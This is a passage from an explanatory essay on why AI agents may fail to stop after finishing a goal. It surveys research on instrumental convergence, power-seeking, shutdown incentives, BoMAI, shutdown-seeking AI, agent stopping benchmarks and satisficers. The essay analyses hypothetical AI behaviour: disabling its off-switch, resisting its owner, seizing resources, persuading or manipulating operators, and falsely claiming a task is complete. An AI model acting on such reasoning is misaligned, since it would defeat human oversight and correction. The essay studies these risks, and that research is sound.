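Rounding may also remove the remaining doubt in real programs. If the broom stores its chance of success as a standard 64-bit number, the doubt in the table becomes too small to represent after 48 rounds, and the stored chance is exactly 1. A program that estimates its chances by simulation becomes unable to detect improvements much sooner, since a sampling error like the fishing boat's 0.003 is already larger than the gain from the second round.

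Neither kind of imprecision is enough to make the broom stop. After 48 rounds, stopping and continuing have the same expected value, so the broom will stop if it breaks ties in favour of inaction but may keep pouring if it takes the first action on its list.

### Charging for effort, and having other things to do

The simplest remedy in the table is a penalty for effort, which makes the broom slightly lazy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a very lazy person might be eager to create a hard-working servant. With the same numbers as before, three rounds of checking gain the lazy broom 0.00875 and incur a penalty of 0.003, for a net gain of 0.00575. If it could instead enchant a second broom for a penalty of 0.002, and that broom would remove practically all the doubt, the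 net gain would be about 0.008. If the penalty applies only to the first broom's own effort, it enchants the helper and stops working, while the helper, which has no penalty, keeps pouring.

The designer could penalise all the effort that a plan sets in motion, whoever makes it. The objective would then have to count the effort of helpers, helpers' helpers and machines bought over the internet, which is much harder to measure than the broom's own trips to the well. Still, the objection is to one way of penalising effort, so it doesn't show that every penalty would fail.

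Competing goals can also limit how much effort an agent puts into any one of them. Most people don't check the front door all night, partly because they want to sleep. But in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extra goals make an agent harder to satisfy. A diver wants only so much oxygen, but if she also wants to improve the world without limit, her wants as a whole have no limit. By the same reasoning, they think that if an AI has even one goal it is never certain of having achieved, it will prefer that all spare resources go towards making success more likely.

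An agent can stop working on the cauldron without stopping work altogether. If it has a second, unlimited goal, it will leave the cauldron as soon as its effort achieves more elsewhere, and the effect on anyone nearby will then depend on that second goal. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that giving an agent several goals doesn't guarantee it will ever stop. But an agent with something better to do is less likely to over-verify any one task, and their conclusion about spare resources applies to an agent that has nothing better left to do.

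The remaining doubt also limits how much the agent can gain from more work. After ten rounds, the doubt is about one in 100,000, so further work could add at most 0.00001 to the broom's score. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has no such limit. By then, the broom's incentive to keep verifying is so weak that a small penalty can outweigh it. If the broom lost 0.001 for taking a neighbour's well, it would leave the well alone, even if taking it would remove all doubt.

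Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of an AI that cares only about painting one car red. It could spend extra energy making sure that the car is red, and more on defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. The defences, unlike the checking, are explained by a requirement that the car *stay* red, which is an objective with no end, like "keep this cauldron full". If the car only has to be red at 1pm, guarding it at 2pm does not help meet the objective.

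### Milk, and the limits of a deadline

Urgency may discourage an agent from gathering resources, because doing so takes time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Enhancing her own intelligence or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would keep you waiting longer. Gallow offers the case as proof that some goals don't call for resource acquisition, but he doesn't recommend it as a safe way to write orders.

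The delay caused by gathering resources is a reason against it only until the milk arrives. Afterwards, Sia may still assign a small probability to having delivered an empty carton or gone to the wrong house. If she did, a replacement would reach you sooner if she delivered it now than if she waited, so she has a reason to check and perhaps go back. The "as soon as possible" condition gives her a reason to hurry but doesn't set a time to give up. She would lose her reason to keep trying only if late milk eventually became worthless, which amounts to a deadline.

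One proposed remedy is therefore to limit a goal in scale and time, for example to one quart of milk within the next ten minutes or a million paperclips today. Once the ten minutes are up, nothing Sia does can change whether the milk came in time. This improves on an order with no date, but effort before the deadline stays unlimited, as with Yudkowsky's 1pm broom. If the cauldron is full at noon and a round takes five minutes, the broom can make 12 more rounds by 1pm. A broom a hundred times faster can make 1,200, and one with a thousand helpers could do far more. A ten-minute limit allows a slow system to do very little, but it gives less protection as the system gets faster.

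An ideal maximiser can't be certain even that its deadline has passed. If the broom's clock reads 1:30pm but the broom gives one chance in a million to the clock being fast and 1pm not having passed, another bucket has a tiny positive expected value. Any penalty for effort larger than that value would stop it, so this matters only for an agent with no such penalty. But if all four premises hold, limits on scale and time together are not strictly enough to make the agent stop.

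An agent with a repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, has future production to protect. If it seized half the world's factories to recount this year's paperclips, people might fight back and wreck next year's production. That risk seems likely to be greater than the chance of a miscount after thousands of recounts. If an agent has a one-off target and nobody can undo the result, it has no future production to protect, so retaliation wouldn't affect its goal. The drawback of a repeating goal is that it gives the agent a reason to protect its factory, its supplies and itself for as long as the goal keeps repeating. The agent would then cooperate with people or try to get beyond their reach, depending on which it expects to keep the factory running more reliably.

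### How much power a bounded goal calls for

The four premises imply that more resources are worth having if they would make success more probable. It doesn't follow that an agent would want a planet's worth, so the premises alone don't establish infrastructure profusion. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware. That target is hard to reach, and the hardware might make a large difference. An agent has much less to gain from more resources when its cauldron is already full with probability 0.999.

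Bostrom makes a wider claim, called *instrumental convergence*, that certain means, such as resources and self-preservation, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it.

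*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides the instrumental convergence claim into three. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

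The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is easy for the ideal broom, because the argument assumes that the broom has only one goal and no reason to save effort. Those assumptions remove Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank. The step to catastrophe also requires that enormous resources remove some remaining doubt that modest ones can't, and that seizing them doesn't put the cauldron at greater risk than it already faces.

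That last condition can be made exact. Tarsney considers an agent that can either stay in its present position or risk a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful one. Suppose the broom's chance of success is $s$ if it stays put. If it tries to seize control of the town, it fails with probability $p$ and scores 0, and otherwise success is certain. The attempt is worthwhile only if

$$1 - p > s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 1 - s.$$

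A broom with a 0.5 chance of filling its cauldron would try to gain power if the risk of failure were below 50 per cent. After three rounds of checking have raised its chance to 0.99875, it would accept only a risk below 0.125 per cent. The more likely it already is to succeed, the less risk it will take to gain power. But the threshold never reaches zero, and a system far more capable than its opponents might get its risk of failure below that level. The threshold also no longer applies if a failed attempt can't endanger the target.

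Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and asks what an expected-utility maximiser with unknown, randomly drawn goals would choose. If one position offers every distribution that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the wider range. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because the agent can then move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The broom's extra bucket moves probability in this way, so over-verification can be seen as a special case of Tarsney's result.

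Most real choices extend an agent's options in some directions and reduce them in others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict how agents with unknown goals will make these choices. His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can eliminate one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the others. An agent that finds nine of the ten outcomes perfect and one worthless scores 1 in A and about 0.92 in B. An agent that finds only one outcome good scores about 0.11 in A and 0.25 in B. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please", and it mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes.

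Once the cauldron is full, the broom seems to need little more to meet its objective, because most ways the rest of the world could go would leave the cauldron full. The broom still has reason to guard against leaks, thieves and perhaps anyone else who might empty the cauldron, but it has little use for power unrelated to keeping it full. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the owner might empty the cauldron, since the broom may then have reason to resist its owner.

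Tarsney thinks that *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would attract most expected-utility maximisers, and that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or who would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek power. He also expects the theory to be uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. The dispute over bounded goals is thus largely about circumstances: how much doubt remains, how easily the agent can remove it and who can stop the agent.

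Gallow is more sceptical. With randomly drawn desires, he finds no bias towards acquiring resources, but he does find one towards choices that "leave less up to chance". The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so an act with a certain outcome is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of his examples, three acts that differ in this way have chances of 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen. This bias is mild and doesn't reliably favour power. Gallow suggests, for instance, that an agent might leave *more* to chance by enhancing its own intelligence, since it couldn't foresee what it would choose afterwards.

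### Does stopping close off too many options?

A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) is a separate reason to expect agents to avoid shutting down. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and it can never leave the shutdown state. Under most ways of distributing those rewards among the states, the agent does better by going where more options remain. Shutdown leaves only one option, so it is seldom the best choice.

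Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in every state and not much different from shutdown. Thorstad sympathises with this objection but points out that it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states.

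The theorem matters less for a narrow end-state objective, because we know which outcomes are rewarded. A broom rewarded only for a full cauldron benefits from keeping an option open only if that option could still affect whether the cauldron is full. If no such options remain, shutting down scores the same as any other action.

### What trained models may lack

The reasoning so far assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and trained models may not be such agents. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, because other agents expose themselves to sure losses and optimisation removes behaviour that does this. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation but calls the assumption substantive, and he is sceptical of this argument for it. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, which could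 keep it from doing so even where power would raise its expected score. The reasoning also doesn't cover agents that accept any plan above a threshold or sample from a trusted range of plans.

Training also puts little pressure on a model to gain the last fraction of a per cent of reliability. Suppose developers reward a model for passing a task, and one way of working succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time while a more exhaustive one succeeds 99.99 per cent. Telling them apart at two standard errors would take about 5,400 attempts with each. Even a small penalty for long answers or wasted steps would outweigh the difference. However, a model might learn to double-check its work on hard tasks, where this helps, and carry the habit over to easy ones. This would look like over-verification, but the model wouldn't be calculating that one more check was worth a gain of 0.0001.

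Thorstad doubts that language models would take an order as literally as the broom does. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange shows that a language model can bring in considerations that its stated goal omits, which the broom's program can't do. But it is weak evidence about behaviour, because it is a single conversation with one model, now an old one, about a plan that almost anyone would recognise as monstrous. A model would find much less to object to in an unnecessary hour of checking or a borrowed password. How models behave during long tasks is better evidence than their answers to a hypothetical question.

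Yudkowsky and Soares grant that developers could train a model to act lazy and easily satisfied, and could even penalise it for doing too much. But they expect any such restraint to be a "surface patch" that wouldn't survive as the model became capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that, in research so far, "push on reality in this direction" has seemed a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too much". The prediction can't yet be tested on superintelligent systems, and people who don't share their view of what is simple have little reason to accept it.

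The forum post *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* offers a more limited hope. It proposes giving AI systems some of the things they may turn out to want that are easy to provide, such as positive reinforcement. It warns that satisfaction would not keep people safe from systems vastly more powerful than humanity, and that a satisfied system might try less hard at its work, though this would be an improvement in an agent that keeps acting after it reaches its target.

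## How stopping conditions are written and checked

If a designer can't count on an agent to stop working on a finished task, she can give it an explicit stopping condition. The condition may depend on the state of the world, the time, the agent's own estimates or an order from a person.

| Form | Example for the broom | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Goal predicate | Stop when the float reads "full" | A faulty float ends the task too early or never |
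| Deadline | Stop at 1pm | Risky shortcuts in the last minutes |
| Effort budget | Stop after 20 pails | Using all 20, or stopping one pail short |
| Confidence threshold | Stop when 95 per cent sure | An overconfident broom stops too early |
| Marginal gain below marginal cost | Stop when another pail would add less than it costs | Poor guesses about what later steps would add |
| No-progress detection | Stop after five pails that don't raise the level | Giving up just before things improve |
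| Learned termination function | Stop when a trained function says so | Stopping on irrelevant cues, such as time spent |
| Outside interruption | Stop when Mickey says so | A reason to prevent the order, or to provoke it |

Real systems usually combine several stopping conditions. A coding agent might stop when the tests pass, when it has used up its budget or when the user cancels the run, whichever happens first.

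### Testing for the goal

A *goal predicate* is a yes-or-no test of the current state. The designer can make every state that passes the test absorbing, so that the episode ends when the agent reaches one. The episode then ends at the right time only if the test is accurate. Suppose a float wrongly reads "full" 5 per cent of the time, and the broom stops at the first "full" reading. Over 20 readings of an empty cauldron, the chance of a false stop is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. If the broom waits for two "full" readings in a row, the chance drops below 5 per cent, provided that the errors are independent. Repeated readings don't help if the float has jammed at the top, because every reading will be "full".

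Temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time, separates goals an agent can finish from goals it can't. Let $p$ stand for "the cauldron is full". The formula $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ holds at some moment, and $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds at every moment. Once the cauldron has been full, $\Diamond p$ stays true, so a broom with this "reach once" goal can stop even if the cauldron then drains. The "maintain" goal $\Box p$ becomes false if the cauldron is ever less than full, but no finite record can prove it true, so a broom with this goal never has grounds to declare the task finished.

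Mickey probably wants something in between, a cauldron that fills and then stays full for long enough to be useful. The formula $\Diamond\Box p$ is too strong because it requires the cauldron to stay full forever from some moment on, and no finite record can prove or disprove that. Adding time limits solves the problem. The condition "within 60 minutes, the cauldron becomes full and then stays full for 30 minutes" can be checked in at most 90 minutes. Once the cauldron is full, the broom has to watch it for half an hour and may then stop.

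### Deadlines and budgets

Checking a deadline requires only a clock, but a deadline changes how an agent behaves as the end approaches. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, built small tasks that isolate this effect. In their "Last Moment" problem, an agent starts in a safe place where it earns nothing. It can jump at any time for a reward of 1, but it lands in a trap where it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, because the episode then ends before the agent loses anything. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't learn this plan, and its best option is to stay put.

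Something similar happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the researchers gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, which they called a "photo finish". The fall didn't reduce its score because the episode was over. The fishing boat skips its engine service in the last ten days for the same reason.

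A tighter deadline limits how long an agent acts, but it can also make dangerous actions worth taking. In another of the tasks, a car waits in a queue nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, with a 50 per cent chance of advancing, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With unlimited time, a driver who stays in the queue is almost certain to get there. A driver who always overtakes gets there with probability $(8/9)^9$, or about 35 per cent, assuming the car stays where it is in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. When time is short, a driver who stays in the queue may not reach the exit before the deadline, and the time-aware agent learned to adapt its mix of safe and dangerous moves to the time and distance left.

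Researchers often cut training episodes short to give the agent more varied experience, even when the task itself has no time limit. If the training program treats the cut-off as a real ending, the agent learns to ignore everything after it. Pardo and colleagues instead add the agent's own estimate of its future rewards at the cut-off, a method they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the method, particularly for two simulated walkers that often reach the time limit. But because the agent now optimises for rewards indefinitely far ahead, designers can no longer rely on short episodes as a safety measure.

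An effort budget caps the pails, tool calls or computing time a system can use. It limits over-verification, because a broom allowed 20 pails can't pour a twenty-first, but it gives a maximiser no reason to use fewer.

### Deciding whether another step is worthwhile

Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to stop gathering information, or waiting, and act. Let $g(x)$ be the expected score if the agent stops with its present information $x$, let $c$ be the cost of one more step, and let $x'$ be what the agent will know after that step. The value of the best policy is

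$$V(x) = \max\{\,g(x),\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\,\}$$

The agent should stop when $g(x)$ is at least as large as the other term. The broom with a penalty of 0.001 per round of checking stopped after three rounds under this rule.

A simpler rule compares $c$ with the expected gain from the next step alone, but this can go wrong when steps work only in combination. Suppose a doctor has a 0.5 chance of making the right diagnosis now. One test would raise it to 0.51, and a second, which is informative only when combined with the first, would raise it to 0.9. If $c$ is 0.05 for each test, the doctor would stop at once under the simple rule, because the first test gains only 0.01. But the two tests together would gain 0.40, which far exceeds their combined $c$ of 0.10. An agent therefore needs some idea of what later steps would gain in order to stop well, and it may not have one.

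A confidence threshold avoids this forecast, since the agent needs to estimate only its chance of success if it stops now. The estimate still has to be accurate. If an agent is right only 80 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence, one in five of its stops will be a mistake. And if the task is impossible, an agent with accurate estimates may never reach the threshold, so it needs another rule for giving up.

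No-progress detection ends a task after a fixed number of steps without improvement, but that number is hard to choose. If a pump needs six strokes before any water comes out, a system that stops after five dry strokes will never get any. A larger number avoids this but wastes more strokes when the well is dry.

Designers can also let a system learn when to stop. In the *options framework* of reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable piece of behaviour with three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a termination function $\beta(s)$, which gives the probability of ending the option in state $s$. For "fetch a pail", $\beta$ might be 0 on the path and 1 beside the cauldron. The designer can write $\beta$ by hand or train it. If reconsidering carries no penalty, an agent with accurate estimates never does worse by choosing afresh at every step, so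 training tends to shorten options unless switching is penalised. When an option ends, the agent chooses another, so a termination function learned for "fetch a pail" doesn't determine when the broom should stop fetching pails altogether.

### How the sign of the reward distorts the ending

Reinforcement learning programs usually give no reward after an episode ends. Whether this makes ending attractive depends on what the agent would have received by continuing. Suppose the agent multiplies a reward's value by a *discount factor* of 0.9 for each step it has to wait. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the agent will keep going rather than end the episode for a final bonus of 5. If the reward is instead −1 at every step, continuing for ever is worth −10, so the agent will choose an immediate failure with a reward of −5.

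The distortion remains when the agent is able to succeed. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and finishing brings no bonus, the total discounted penalty for a path of $n$ steps is $10(1-0.9^n)$. This is 4.69 for six steps and 5.22 for seven. An agent that can fail immediately for a penalty of 5 will therefore complete the task from six steps away but give up from seven.

One remedy is to extend the step reward beyond the ending. If the agent keeps receiving 1 per step after it takes the bonus, ending is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$, more than the 10 from carrying on. In the negative case, an immediate failure is now worth −14, which is worse than carrying on. The agent then chooses between endings based on the bonus or the failure itself.

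In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found both distortions in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. In the method they studied, a neural network called a *discriminator* is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that resemble the expert's. One common formula for this reward is never negative, so extra steps can raise the agent's total. In the paper's example, the expert takes two steps, from the start to a midpoint and then to the goal. A detour goes from the start to the midpoint and back, then follows the expert's route. The reward is about 0.30 for each step towards the midpoint, 0.48 for the final step and close to 0 for the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the agent scores higher by looping than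 by copying the expert.

This *survival bias* had large effects in their experiments. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, using 600 human demonstrations. With the never-negative reward, the agent failed completely. It learned quickly once the researchers also trained a reward for the absorbing state, so that reaching the end could be worth something. On Hopper, where staying upright is part of the task, the bias helped instead. An agent given the same reward at every step by an untrained discriminator reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. A good result on such a task may therefore come more from the sign of the reward than from what the agent learned from the expert.

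When the reward is always negative, agents tend to end the episode as soon as they can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*. It also notes that when an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task, the trained absorbing-state reward doesn't distinguish between them, which can hinder learning.

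### Interruption, and an episode that ends at the door

A maximiser has a reason to avoid interruption while its target is unfinished. Suppose the cauldron is empty, the broom has a 0.99 chance of filling it if left alone, and there is a 0.1 chance that Mickey will switch the broom off first. The expected score is $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$, and disabling the switch would raise it to 0.99. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan even if the broom doesn't value its own existence. Once the cauldron is almost certainly full, disabling the switch can raise the expected score only slightly. Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 to adjust an agent's utilities so that it is always indifferent to whether someone presses its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think the exact weighting this requires would be considerably harder to produce in a trained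 system than a plain desire for shutdown.

Another approach is to arrange the ending so that the agent gains nothing from power over the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards between 0 and 1, and it maximises only the reward from the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator after he leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. In a later paper on the design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

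Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the limit of long experience, BoMAI collects reward at least as well as a human would and, under a further assumption, probably doesn't seek power outside the room. The strongest objection is that this assumption may not hold, because BoMAI plans with whichever model of the world it finds most probable, and a false model can fit its experience as well as the true one. For example, it might conclude that its reward is the number left in the computer's memory after the episode, which someone outside could later change. An agent that believed this would have a reason to influence the outside world even with the door locked.

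The design discourages such beliefs by favouring models that need less memory. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence is that, among programs scoring above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, but it falls well short of showing that the assumption holds for a general intelligence. They have only an informal argument for the period before the limit, which is that the agent will learn early that an open door means no more reward. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", so nobody can check this by running it.

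Because BoMAI's rewards are never negative, the operator leaving early can only reduce its total reward, which gives it a reason to keep him in the room. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside, and answer that he could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. This helps less against an agent that persuades without making threats. They accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing solutions, whether or not they are correct, and suggest using later episodes to look for flaws. The agent is also indifferent to what happens when somebody acts on its advice, so the design doesn't protect against harmful advice that the operator fails to recognise.

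### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, in an environment that stops it from reaching that goal until it has done something useful. For example, its shutdown button might be in a safe, which people open in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it can open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal also works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

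Over-verification is less of a problem for an AI whose goal is to shut itself down than for one whose goal is to make paperclips. An AI that has shut down can't check whether it succeeded. Nor can it falsely believe that it has already succeeded, because, as Goldstein and Robinson point out, any agent that is thinking can be certain that it still exists. It may still worry beforehand that the attempt will fail and that people will prevent another, which would be a reason to disempower them first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people would give them a chance to stop it, so attempting to shut down would be more reliable. This reply is weaker for an AI that is confident it can disempower them.

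Goldstein and Robinson think it would be fairly easy to train an AI to seek shutdown, by rewarding it whenever it presses its shutdown button. However, the AI might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. They also mention earlier work suggesting that systematically negative rewards would lead an AI to seek shutdown. In that case, the designer would want the termination bias that causes problems in imitation learning.

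Soares and colleagues raise the most serious objection, which is that an AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers could learn from such failures. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing images, designers can shut it down and change the next version's environment so that misbehaviour is no longer the best way to get shut down. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a "slow shutdown", which first reduces the AI's computing power until it can do very little. Their approach works if the first provocation is mild, but if the quickest way to be switched off is to do something terrible, the harm comes before the shutdown and building a better version can't undo it. They allow that it may be impossible to design a suitable environment for a superintelligent AI, though they doubt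 that anyone could easily prove this.

### When language-model agents stop

Language-model agents work through a task in a series of steps, such as searches, commands and edits. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes three stopping problems in its classification of agent failures. In a *termination miss*, the agent continues after the task is complete. In *premature termination*, it stops before the task is complete. In a *step loop*, it repeats earlier steps without justification. These labels describe what an agent does, not why, so a termination miss may have a cause other than over-verification.

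A failed tool is a good test of whether agents stop for the right reasons. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool and, in the main experiments, a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool failed and every search returned an irrelevant paragraph. The researchers asked each agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

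Giving the agents more information didn't solve the problem. When the prompt stated the budget, the smaller models gave 51 to 79 per cent of their answers on the last permitted action. These models treated the budget as a deadline. When the researchers doubled it, the models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, after roughly twice as many searches, and were no more successful. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked.

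A rule outside the model did tie stopping to the evidence. After five consecutive results that the agent had judged useless, the software running the agent removed every option except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 0.50 to 0.60, and agents stopped at the same point even with a doubled budget. But for several models, simply stating the budget led to equal or higher success, so a good score doesn't show why an agent stopped.

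Zhang and colleagues simulated the tool failures and chose a threshold of five for tools that recover after at most three bad results. If tools recover more slowly, the rule can trigger slightly too soon. Without the rule, only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence in deciding when to stop, which may mean the problem is shrinking in stronger models. It still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the rule would have triggered, but the researchers ran it on only 100 questions.

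Training can improve a model's decision about when to stop. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a model has to compare answering now with what it might still learn. They trained small language models on pairs of nearly identical medical conversations. In one, the last question and answer had raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the model should stop. In the other, they replaced that exchange with a less useful one, so the model should continue. Each example also included a written reason for stopping or continuing.

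The trained model reached a correct diagnosis more often than a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. With ordinary training, without the pairs, the model learned to stop as conversations grew longer, whatever they contained. A version of CaRT for mathematics solved more competition problems with less reasoning. The patients were simulated, however. A separate model chose the questions, so the experiments don't show whether one model could learn both what to ask and when to stop. The trained model's advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training data hadn't focused on.

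A different approach is to let the agent propose stopping and have a separate program check the proposal. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) requires an agent to submit a certificate before it can declare a task complete. The certificate links every part of the answer to records of what the agent's tools returned. The program checks that each record is genuine and relevant, and recomputes any derived figures. If a check fails, the agent has to continue.

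Liu tested this on synthetic data tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and comparing it with an existing controller that decides when an agent has finished. In the 66 runs that started from incomplete work, the controller allowed a premature, unsupported stop in 40 and the certificate system in none. A system that never let an agent stop would also score zero, so the number of tasks completed matters too. Across all 132 runs, including 66 that started from finished work, the certificate system reached a supported answer in 97 and the controller in 92. Neither refused to stop when the work was already finished, which implies that the certificate system completed only about 31 of the 66 unfinished tasks, against 26 for the controller. Its main effect was to turn false claims of success into tasks that were openly unfinished. That is valuable to a user, but it took about 0.9 extra decision turns and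 4,650 extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run.

In a separate test, Liu introduced eight kinds of fault into saved pieces of work. The certificate system accepted none of the 288 faulty cases, while a critic program accepted 252. Liu acknowledges that the faults matched what the certificate was built to check, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unexpected ones. The result also depends on an accurate record of what the tools returned and a correct list of what the task requires.

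Verifying a stop, even perfectly, does not show whether the system caused side effects. Liu excludes an agent's effects, safety and alignment from what a certificate establishes. A certificate could prove from accurate readings that the cauldron is full even if the agent broke the sorcerer's glassware while filling it.

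## Agents designed to settle for good enough

A stopping condition limits how long an agent works on a task, but the agent may still rank its plans as a maximiser would. Some researchers would rather change how the agent chooses plans, so that it doesn't pursue tiny further gains. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates this aim with an AI that is told to paint one car pink, and paints it and stops because it isn't optimising very hard.

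The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who introduced the term *satisficing* in the 1950s. Simon thought that people seldom have the time or information to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level, look at options as they turn up, and take one that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above £300,000 without waiting for a higher one. AI safety researchers hope that this approach would also keep a powerful system away from extreme plans.

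### Capping the score, or accepting a threshold

Suppose we want an AI to make nine paperclips. One designer gives it a point for each paperclip up to the ninth and none after that, and has it maximise its expected points. Another gives it a point for every paperclip, but lets it accept any plan with an expected total of at least nine. People call both designs satisficers, although they behave very differently.

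| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected score, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 |
| 0.999 chance of ten | 9.99 | 8.991 |
| 0.9999 chance of ten, after filling the town with counting machines | 9.999 | 8.9991 |
| $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$, otherwise none | 10 | almost 0 |

The AI with the capped score picks the counting machines, for the same reason that the maximising broom keeps topping up a full cauldron. Stuart Armstrong notes in the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that the AI with the threshold may take the 0.9 chance and stop there. That AI may just as well take the last plan, which will almost certainly produce nothing. This seemed so odd to a commenter on Armstrong's post that he found the capped version a more natural meaning of "satisficer".

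Combining the two designs avoids the lottery. If the AI accepts any plan with an expected *capped* score of at least 8, the 0.9 chance still passes and the lottery fails. The broom that settles for a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron is an example of this combination. But the plan with the counting machines also passes, because a threshold allows the AI to stop early without requiring it to.

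### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser

Armstrong's main objection concerns an AI that can rewrite its own program. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score $U$, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one, so in general

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser is at work}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer is at work}].$$

If reaching its threshold directly would be complicated, it may be easier for a satisficer to become a maximiser and leave the details to the new program. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are about as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to ban this change.

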